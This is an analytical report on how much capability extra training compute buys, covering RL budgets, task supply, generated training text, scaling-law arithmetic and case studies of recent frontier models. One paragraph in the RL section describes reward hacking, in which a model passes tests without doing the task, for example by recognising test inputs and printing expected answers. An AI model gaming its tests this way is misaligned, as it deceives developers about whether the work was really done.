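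If RL always needed 10,000 times as much compute as pretraining, its performance curve would start later but have the same slope. The slope would be lower only if information per token fell during training, which can happen when rollouts get longer.

Some bits are also more useful than others. Much of what a model learns in pretraining is about the wording of particular documents, while a bit from RL is about whether an approach works. Cheng and colleagues used about 1.6 million rollouts in the first 200 steps of each run, which could have carried at most 200 kilobytes of information about success. That was enough to raise mathematics scores in models with 12 and 14 billion parameters, probably because the models already had most of the necessary skills and only needed to learn when to use them.

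More detailed scoring has limited benefits. *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?* (2026) notes that scoring the intermediate steps gives the model more signal but takes extra compute. Xiaomi's grader compares the attempts in a group and favours better and shorter solutions. A perfect ranking of 16 attempts contains 44 bits, compared with at most 16 bits from pass/fail scores. This increase is less than threefold, while the gap is a factor of several hundred thousand.

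Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) objects to the test-score argument because data on RL scaling are thin and the cost of reaching a given level of ability falls quickly. Both points are fair, though falling costs don't show that RL scales well. The information argument explains why RL needs a good pretrained model but is a poor guide to how far RL can go. Ord's warning about diminishing returns is stronger, and Meta's logarithmic curves are consistent with it.

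### Finding enough tasks

At 1,568 tasks per update, a month of training at the imaginary site would use 13 million tasks if none were repeated. Public collections are much smaller. Khatri and colleagues trained on about 52,000 mathematics problems, Cheng and colleagues used 48,000 mathematics problems and 5,000 coding problems, and the chess study used 156,000 puzzles.

A model can train on the same task far more times than on the same text, because it produces new attempts each time. ScaleRL's largest run took 7,400 steps, so at the stated batch size of 2,048 problems, it must have gone through its collection nearly 300 times. At that rate, 13 million uses would require only about 46,000 distinct tasks.

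Finding tasks of the right difficulty is harder. The model learns nothing from a group of attempts that all succeed or all fail. With 16 attempts per group, this happens in about 85% of groups when the model's success rate is either 1% or 99%. ScaleRL permanently drops a problem once the model solves it 90% of the time, so a collection has fewer usable problems as the model improves. The developer then needs harder tasks, which are also harder for people to write and check.

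One way to get more use from a collection of tasks is to teach the model to solve the ones it currently can't. *CoScale-RL* (2026) gives the model worked solutions to these problems and moves each one into RL once the model can solve it some of the time. It also cites work that turns pretraining text into questions and answers for RL, which could create a very large number of tasks, but mostly ones with short answers rather than long projects.

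The breadth of the training problems matters too, because improvement in one subject doesn't reliably carry over to others. When Cheng and colleagues trained a Qwen model and a Gemma model on the same mathematics problems, both got better at mathematics, but on many other tasks one improved while the other got worse. Adding coding problems to Qwen's training improved its coding but didn't help on every task. RL also reduced the average number of different approaches Qwen used over 16 attempts at a question, from 3.24 to 2.66. In mathematics, the trained models usually did better than the originals on the first attempt but solved fewer problems when given 1,024 attempts.

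A company that wants a general-purpose agent therefore needs environments for many kinds of work, with software, files, tools and a reliable test for each task. Xiaomi trains across several fields at once and varies the software through which the model uses its tools, which it says improves generalisation. How much a company should pay for a task depends on how much it spends on computing to train on it. A month at the imaginary site costs about $510 million in capital charges, or $38 for each group of 16 rollouts. If the developer runs ten groups on each task, the computing costs about $380 per task. Paying an expert a few hundred dollars to write and check a task could then be worthwhile, but at several thousand dollars per task, the developer would spend more on tasks than on the site.

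Poor tests waste compute through reward hacking, in which a model scores well without doing the task, for example by writing a program that recognises the test inputs and prints the expected answers. If 1% of attempts solve a hard problem properly and 3% trick the test, three quarters of the successes that RL reinforces are tricks, and the model will use them more often in later rollouts. The score keeps rising, so developers can't see the problem in the learning curve. A developer who discovers it after a week may have to return to an older checkpoint, which at the imaginary site means losing about $120 million in capital charges. Grading attempts more carefully, as Xiaomi does with an eighth of its RL budget, costs little by comparison.

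### Text written by models

Developers generate training text by having models rewrite web pages in a clearer style or as questions and answers, write new textbooks and exercises, or record their reasoning on problems whose answers a program can check. Rewriting keeps the facts of the original, so it is less likely to introduce errors than writing from memory, but it adds little new information.

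Rewriting each document once would double the imaginary site's supply of text and halve the number of passes. A rewritten token is probably worth more than an exact repeat, since the model can't memorise the wording, but less than a token from a new source.

The chess study used a pretrained model's guesses about how a game might continue to construct reasoning for each puzzle, then trained models to produce that reasoning before the answer. In a controlled comparison with the same number of training puzzles, the larger models trained this way solved more puzzles within 16 attempts than models trained on answers alone, especially harder puzzles. Kim and colleagues' experiment with text from several averaged models also suggests that training on generated text can help.

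Checking answers isn't enough to make generated text safe for training, because even correct solutions can make a model worse at other tasks. Cheng and colleagues trained their two models on 40,000 correct mathematics solutions written by a larger Qwen model. The Gemma model got worse at every kind of task outside mathematics. The smaller Qwen model also got worse in many areas but improved in some, and on one difficult science test it beat the versions trained with RL. Cheng and colleagues think Qwen did better than Gemma because its teacher came from the same family.

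The best-known danger is that quality falls when each generation of models trains on the last one's output. Suppose a rare fact appears about once, on average, in a body of generated text. Even if the model reproduces every frequency perfectly, the fact will be missing by chance 37% of the time. If each new model trains only on the previous one's text, a lost fact can't return, so about 73% of such facts are gone after five generations and 84% after ten. Real models can lose rare facts faster, because developers often make the models favour their most probable answers.

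This decline depends on discarding the original text. If each generation of models also trains on the human-written documents, a fact that one model leaves out is still available to the next. Tests, tools and human corrections can also add information that the earlier model didn't have. Generated text is therefore most useful as an addition to human text or when something outside the model can check it. However, the chess and mathematics experiments were small, and neither tested trillions of generated tokens in pretraining.

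### How much of the gigawatt these uses could absorb

The compute needed to generate text depends mostly on the model's size. Generating 100 trillion tokens with a model that has 40 billion active parameters takes 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP. If generation is a quarter as efficient as training, that uses about 1% of the imaginary site's 100 days. Generating the same amount with the 2.4-trillion-parameter model would use more than 60%. A developer would normally use a small model for rewriting and save the large one for difficult material, so a few per cent of the site's time is a reasonable allowance.

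RL could take much more, as Epoch AI expects for a 10 GW run. MiMo-V2.6-Pro is a better guide to current practice, because Xiaomi has published what it spent. By the usual formula, its pretraining on 30 trillion tokens took 7.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which would cost about $12.6 million on H100s at $2.40 an hour and 40% utilisation. Its RL therefore cost about a fifth as much as its pretraining. That is well above R1-Zero's 3.75%, and the best share may rise further with larger budgets, judging by the chess study's 32%.

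**A plan that gives RL 20 to 30 of the 100 days is consistent with this evidence.** The chips could spend all 100 days on rollouts that look useful, but the developer would need enough hard, varied and well-tested tasks. The published curves also don't show whether the model would keep improving. Even a 30-day stage would be about 750 times the size of Xiaomi's run.

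## Judging what capability the compute bought

The planning figure for the imaginary site, 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP, is about six times the estimated training compute for Grok 4. How much better the model gets depends on how far the extra compute lowers its error and how much lower error helps with real tasks.

### Why error falls slowly

For a dense model of the best size, the corrected Chinchilla formula reduces to

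**error = 1.82 + constant / compute^0.178**

Even a perfect model would have a loss of 1.82 nats per token. The loss is higher when the model assigns a lower probability, on average, to the token that comes next. Ten times the compute cuts the part of the loss above 1.82 by about a third, because 10^0.178 is about 1.5.

| Training compute (FLOP) | Error above the floor | Total error |
|---|---|---|
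| 4 × 10²⁴ | 0.111 | 1.929 |
| 4 × 10²⁵ | 0.074 | 1.891 |
| 4 × 10²⁶ | 0.049 | 1.866 |
| 4 × 10²⁷ | 0.033 | 1.850 |

The last tenfold increase lowers the total error by 0.9%, from 1.866 to 1.850. At 1.866, the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 6.46 equally likely tokens, and at 1.850 this falls to 6.36.

Error falls slowly because training compute is roughly proportional to parameters times tokens, so ten times the compute allows only about 3.2 times as many of each. The error above the floor has two terms, one shrinking with roughly the cube root of parameters and the other with roughly the cube root of tokens, so 3.2 times as many of each reduces it by a factor of about 1.5. Halving it takes about 50 times the compute. A common explanation is that a model learns frequent patterns first, and each further pattern is rarer, so learning it reduces the average error less.

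These figures are extrapolated far beyond the training runs used to fit the formula. If the true floor were 0.03 lower, the site's model would have about twice as much left to gain as the table suggests.

### From lower error to useful work

In late 2026, OpenAI published the pretraining error of its models, which corresponds poorly to their usefulness. The newsletter writer Zvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have nearly the same error, though GPT-5.2 came almost three years later and can do far more. Most of OpenAI's progress in that period must have come after pretraining. The error began to fall again with GPT-5.3.

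Small differences in error can accompany large differences in ability. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, writes that a model with an error of about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics. Microsoft's MAI-2 Base, tested on the same text with the same tokenizer, had an error of 0.819, only 8% higher. Zvi doubts that the lower error alone caused the jump in ability, since many things improve at once.

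Both numbers are far below the Chinchilla floor of 1.82, because the floor depends on the text and the tokenizer. Errors are therefore comparable only when the text and tokenizer are the same. The errors in OpenAI's series may not be comparable with each other, since the company changed tokenizers between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. OpenAI also admits its test text is small, and Toby Ord suspects that the way OpenAI measured error produced the shape of the curve.

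A small improvement can matter in a long task. If a model gets each of 50 steps right 98% of the time, it finishes the task 36% of the time. At 99% per step, it finishes 61% of the time. But the average error covers every token, including many choices of wording, so we can't tell from it whether the model improved at the steps that matter.

Benchmarks, the standard tests of AI models, add a distortion of their own. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, model a score as an S-shaped curve:

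score = 1 / (1 + e^(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))

A company can make the same improvement in a model look large or small by its choice of benchmark. Ten times the compute improves a model by roughly 0.39 units. On a benchmark with a slope of 5 (an invented value), that improvement raises the score from 50% to 87% if the model's capability started level with the benchmark's difficulty. The score rises only from 0.7% to 4% if the model started one unit below that level, and from 99.3% to 99.9% if it started one unit above.

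Good benchmark scores may not carry over to real work either. Benchmark designers need tasks that a program can mark as right or wrong, and these tend to be tidier than real work tasks. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compares forecasts based on benchmarks with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. From June to October 2026, the length of the real research tasks that OpenAI's models could complete 80% of the time grew much more slowly than those forecasts implied.

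### The value of ten times the compute

The best measured link between training compute and general ability comes from Ho and colleagues. They fitted their S-shaped curve to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, which put every model's capability and every benchmark's difficulty on one scale. GPT-4 scores 1.60 and GPT-5 scores 2.65. Epoch AI publishes a rescaled version, the Epoch Capabilities Index.

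Capability grows roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of compute:

**capability = k × ln(compute) + b**

Here k is the benefit of more compute, and b stands for everything else, including training methods and data. Ho and colleagues estimated k within three families of Meta's Llama models, because the models in a family share a recipe and differ mainly in compute.

| Family | k | Gain from ten times the compute | Yearly fall in compute needed (95% range) |
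|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | 0.18 | 0.41 | 5-fold (2 to 10) |
| LLaMA 2 | 0.20 | 0.46 | 4-fold (1 to 10) |
| LLaMA 3.1 | 0.12 | 0.28 | 20-fold (7 to 50) |
| Average | 0.168 | 0.39 | about 6-fold |

The best models improved by 0.55 units a year over the whole period and by 0.69 a year after April 2024, so ten times the compute gives about the same improvement as seven to eight months of progress. Epoch AI finds that the top score on its index has risen 14 points a year since September 2024, so a tenfold increase in compute corresponds to roughly 8 to 10 points.

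METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, measures the length of the tasks that a model can complete in half of its attempts, counted in human working time. Ho and colleagues also relate capability to this measure. By their formula, ten times the compute makes the tasks about four times as long. Naam's data suggest that the gain on real work would be smaller.

This evidence is limited for a gigawatt site. The value of k comes from only twelve models, none of them a reasoning model. Meta's largest took 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, and the imaginary site's run would use about 80 times as much. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* explains that compute figures for closed models, especially recent ones, are scarce, so outsiders can't easily check the slope for the most advanced models.

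### Separating compute from better methods

Compute and methods have improved together, so a simple chart of capability against compute makes gains from methods look like gains from compute. Ho and colleagues fixed k using the Llama families, then subtracted the effect of compute from each model's capability and measured how fast the remainder, b, grew. Among the best models, it grew by about 0.30 units a year. The compute needed for a given capability therefore fell by a factor of about 6 each year (e^(0.30/0.168)).

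On that estimate, methods account for a little over half of the yearly gain of 0.55 units. The remaining 0.25 units correspond to a 4.5-fold increase in compute, which fits the growth Epoch AI measures in the largest runs.

The yearly saving is very uncertain, ranging from none to 50-fold across the three families. The central estimate rises to ninefold if we look only at the models with the best methods at any time, instead of the most capable models. Epoch AI assumed a threefold saving in its update on the length of training runs. A year of better methods is worth 0.18 units at threefold and 0.37 at ninefold, the latter being nearly as much as a cluster ten times the size.

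Most of the spread comes from k. If compute helped less, methods must have done more to produce the same progress, which is why LLaMA 3.1, with the lowest k, gives the highest rate of improvement in methods. Ho and colleagues distrust that result but found no good reason to leave it out. They also assume that a better method saves the same proportion of compute at every scale. If some methods save more in larger runs, the effects of compute and methods are harder to separate.

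Epoch AI finds that models without reasoning training improved by 6 points a year on the index, while the frontier improved by 14 points a year after reasoning models arrived. As a rough estimate, more than half of the recent pace therefore seems to depend on a change in method, though that method also uses a lot of compute.

### GPT-4.5, GPT-5 and Grok 4

GPT-4.5 scored 2.09, 0.49 above GPT-4. Epoch AI's estimates imply it used three times GPT-4's compute, but tmychow's *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting* puts the ratio at ten, which better fits the cost figures at the start of this report. A tenfold increase would explain 0.39 of the improvement, leaving only 0.10 for two years of better methods, which at the usual pace would have added about 0.6.

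So GPT-4.5 improved about as much as expected from its compute. tmychow extrapolated benchmark scores from eight Llama 3 models and also found that GPT-4.5 was on the trend or slightly above it. OpenAI's published error rates also show a real gain, which its later models didn't match until GPT-5.5, more than a year later.

GPT-4.5 disappointed customers because cheaper models had improved faster. OpenAI's reasoning model o1, released two months earlier, scored 2.28. Epoch's Josh You, quoted by Transformer, believes OpenAI thought GPT-4.5 was worse at coding than a smaller Anthropic model released the previous October. The general index, however, ranks GPT-4.5 above that model. According to Lockwood's chronology, OpenAI deprecated GPT-4.5 after two months and shut it down after five.

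GPT-5 followed in August 2025 with a score of 2.65, a gain of 0.56 over GPT-4.5. At k = 0.168, achieving that gain through compute alone would have taken about 28 times GPT-4.5's compute. The multiple is 16 with the highest value of k and over 100 with the lowest. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI used less compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5.

Epoch AI credits new RL methods with a tenfold reduction in pretraining. It infers that OpenAI didn't apply them to GPT-4.5 itself because RL on a larger model needs more compute for every trial, and because the company lacked the time and suitable training data. OpenAI was short of time because Anthropic's models were ahead at coding and customers had been expecting a GPT-5 since 2023.

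Grok 4 is the clearest case of a model that used a lot of compute without taking the lead. It used roughly 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP but scored 2.51, level with OpenAI's older o3 and 0.14 below GPT-5. Andrew Lohn of Georgetown University told Transformer that xAI "kind of tried to brute force their way to a result". If GPT-5 used as much compute as GPT-4.5, xAI needed 6 to 18 times as much compute as OpenAI would have needed for the same score. The range reflects two estimates of GPT-4.5's compute, and the gap is wider if GPT-5 used less.

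### Claude Mythos Preview and Muse Wonder

In its system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic cites a "large increase in capabilities" as the reason for limiting the model to a few partners in a cybersecurity programme. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* puts the jump at more than eight months of progress in two months. The Llama slope implies almost exactly eight months of progress for ten times the compute.

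It is unclear whether Anthropic increased compute that much, because there are no reliable figures for the Opus models just before Mythos, which are the right comparison. The safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt speculates that Anthropic used around 10²⁷ FLOP for Mythos, judging by its total supply of chips. Anthropic said that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from early 2025, used less than 10²⁶ FLOP and cost a few tens of millions of dollars, in a statement reproduced by Willison (2025).

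Other clues point to a larger model. Leaked material described a new tier above Opus, and Anthropic charged five times as much for Mythos Preview as for Opus 4.6, though scarce chips may partly explain the price. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that Claude Fable 5, a related model released in June, beat the previous leader by 7 points on a test of factual knowledge. Among open models, accuracy on that test rises strongly with size. The case for a bigger pretraining run is good but circumstantial.

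Less is known about the compute used to train Muse Wonder. Meta has named Prometheus as the training site, but its *Introducing Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full* (2026) does not include a figure for training compute.

The possible range is wide. The 83,000 GB200s in Meta's 150 MW site would supply 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 100 days at 40% utilisation and 85% goodput. A full gigawatt would supply about five times as much. The difference corresponds to 0.27 units, or about half a year of progress.

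### Site size and model quality

The Free Press Journal reports that Artificial Analysis gave Muse Wonder Full a score of 56 on its Intelligence Index. Only Claude Opus 5.5 did better, with 58, while GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Fable 5.1 each scored 53. The standard Muse Wonder scored 52. Muse Wonder Full led on a test of very long coding tasks, but Opus 5.5 and Astra both beat it on another coding test.

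In May 2026, Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* judged that only five companies could afford to train leading models and that three of them, including Meta and xAI, were getting little for their money. It said there was no obvious reason to think Meta would ever produce a cutting-edge general model, but Meta had one five months later.

| Company | Computing site | Independent result |
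|---|---|---|
| xAI, 2025 | Colossus, then thought the only single site large enough for a 10²⁷ FLOP run | Grok 4 level with o3, behind GPT-5 |
| Meta, April 2026 | Prometheus partly built | Muse Spark behind two open Chinese models on most benchmarks |
| OpenAI, September 2026 | about 100,000 GPUs in the run | GPT-6 Astra, 53 |
| Meta, October 2026 | Prometheus, with hundreds of thousands of GPUs | Muse Wonder Full, 56 |

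Capability doesn't track site size in these cases, and xAI's later history weakens the link further. Its second site, Colossus 2, has close to a gigawatt, yet the company rents $26 billion worth of GPUs a year to Anthropic and Google, according to *The Future of Meta Superintelligence* (Kan, Martin-Prin and colleagues, 2026). Those customers have better models and will pay more for much of xAI's hardware than xAI expects to gain from using it.

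It is hard to tell how much large sites contributed to Meta's rise from Muse Spark to Muse Wonder, because Meta changed too many things at once. It had hired researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Kan and colleagues report that it also moved about 3,000 engineers to building RL tasks and recorded its employees' screens to make those tasks realistic. Meta says that Muse Spark had already matched its older Llama 4 Maverick with less than a tenth of the compute. By the Llama slope, that saving is equivalent to replacing a 100 MW cluster with a 1 GW one.

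Mark Zuckerberg credits both "a large amount of compute and investment" and "very rigorous scientific work", in an interview quoted in Engadget's *Meta says it's caught up to the frontier with its latest Wonder AI models*. A controlled test would involve training the same design on the same kind of data with two amounts of compute, then giving both models the same post-training and the same reasoning time during tests. Meta may have done this internally, but it has published no such comparison for Muse Wonder.

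Broad scores can also hide what a company chose to improve. GPT-6 Astra leads Claude Fable 5.1 by 166 points to 164 on Epoch's general index but trails it by 164 to 167 on software engineering, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*.

### The case against giant clusters

Lockwood argued in May 2026 that AI no longer needs giant supercomputers. In his account, Microsoft and OpenAI concluded from GPT-4 that a much larger machine would produce a much better model. He says Microsoft built the machine and OpenAI trained GPT-4.5, but the result wasn't worth the effort.

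His first reason is that the newest chips are hard to operate. They come with new processors, network cards and software, so the largest runs hit faults that nobody has documented and no automatic system can repair. This is true, but companies can reduce the problem. Meta's goodput of over 85% in pretraining Muse Wonder suggests that a run on new hardware can become fairly reliable after enough repairs.

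The history of GPT-4.5 also fits his argument less well than it seems. Lockwood's page of notes, *GPT 4.5*, quotes OpenAI's chief system architect as saying that no single cluster had enough compute, so the company had to train across several. Some of the difficulty therefore came from clusters that were too small.

Serving cost is a stronger objection. GPT-4.5 cost $75 per million input tokens and $150 per million output tokens, against $5 and $15 for GPT-4o. Lockwood infers from the input prices that GPT-4.5 needed about 120 GPUs, assuming that the profit margins were similar and that GPT-4o fitted on one eight-GPU server. The same calculation with output prices gives 80, and neither margin is public. But any model that needed so much hardware would have been hard to sell in 2025.

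Newer hardware has weakened this objection, since a 72-chip rack can serve models too large for eight-chip servers. A company can also train a smaller model to imitate a large one, as Epoch AI notes, and sell only the smaller one. A model trained at a huge site doesn't have to be expensive, either. Muse Wonder costs $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens, the same as Claude Opus 5.5, although Meta offers the Full version only to subscribers.

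Lockwood's third reason is that OpenAI's first reasoning model impressed people more than GPT-4.5 and apparently needed a smaller machine. His evidence for the smaller machine is indirect. OpenAI released the two models close together, Microsoft had announced no second giant cluster, and OpenAI never described the reasoning model as hard to train. Epoch's analysis of GPT-5 supports his view for 2025.

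That advantage was partly temporary, because reasoning training started from such a small base. Epoch AI cites an estimate that its compute could grow tenfold every four months. At that rate, if it began at 1% of pretraining compute, it would equal pretraining after eight months, and further growth would require much larger clusters. In the chess experiments described earlier, RL achieved more when it started from a better pretrained model, so success with RL can also be a reason to train a larger base model.

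Hardware delays explain some of the lull in pretraining. You estimates that OpenAI had about 500,000 GPUs at the start of 2025 and that a 10²⁷ FLOP run would have needed at least 200,000. Using close to half the fleet for three months "would be pretty irresponsible", he told Transformer, since the company also had to run experiments and serve users. If each new GPT model took 100 times the compute of the last, computing capacity would have to grow tenfold a year to release one every two years, or nearly fivefold a year to release one every three years.

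You didn't expect a pretraining run of 10²⁷ FLOP until 2027. If Greenblatt's guess about Mythos is right, Anthropic did one about a year earlier than that. Together with the fall in OpenAI's pretraining error since GPT-5.3, this is good evidence that larger or better base models became worthwhile again in 2026. It is weaker evidence for the value of larger clusters, because better methods also reduce error and OpenAI hasn't published how much compute it used for each model.

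Lockwood attributes continued building mostly to sunk cost. Developers planned the largest sites when GPT-4 was new, and such sites take years to finish. Microsoft, for example, bought the land for Fairwater in Wisconsin in 2023. But sunk cost can't explain projects that began after GPT-4.5 disappointed its users. Kan and colleagues show satellite images of Meta's Iowa site, which was empty in May 2025 and had a gigawatt of capacity under construction a year later.

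New construction doesn't prove that anyone needs a gigawatt for one training run, since companies have other work for these sites. Lockwood may well be right on this narrower point. His broader claim, that scaling laws failed with GPT-4.5, conflicts with the benchmark data. The model improved about as much as the trend predicted, but a tenfold increase in compute brought less improvement than many people had hoped.

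### Checking a claim about a new cluster

When a company says that a new cluster will produce a much better model, a reader can check the claim in this order:

1. **Find the compute of the run.** A site ten times the size may host a run only twice as large, if the company uses a smaller share of it or trains for less time.
2. **Compare it with the last model's run.** Each factor of ten is worth about 0.39 units of capability, or 0.28 to 0.46 across the three Llama families. The imaginary site's run, at six times Grok 4's compute, should gain about 0.30. That is a little over half the difference between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.
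3. **Take out the gains from better methods.** These have added roughly 0.3 units a year, and the company could have had most of them on its old cluster.
4. **Look for smaller runs with the same recipe.** Several models of different sizes on one smooth curve are much better evidence than a single impressive model.
5. **Check how the company measures the jump.** Errors need the same text and tokenizer, and benchmark scores need similar amounts of thinking time. The test should also resemble the work customers want done.
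6. **Allow for the release date.** If the model comes out ten months from now, the best models will have gained about 0.46 units by then at the long-run pace, more than ten times the compute would provide.
7. **Ask what the model will cost to use.** GPT-4.5 was better than GPT-4o on the general index, but few customers had a use for it at fifteen times the input price.
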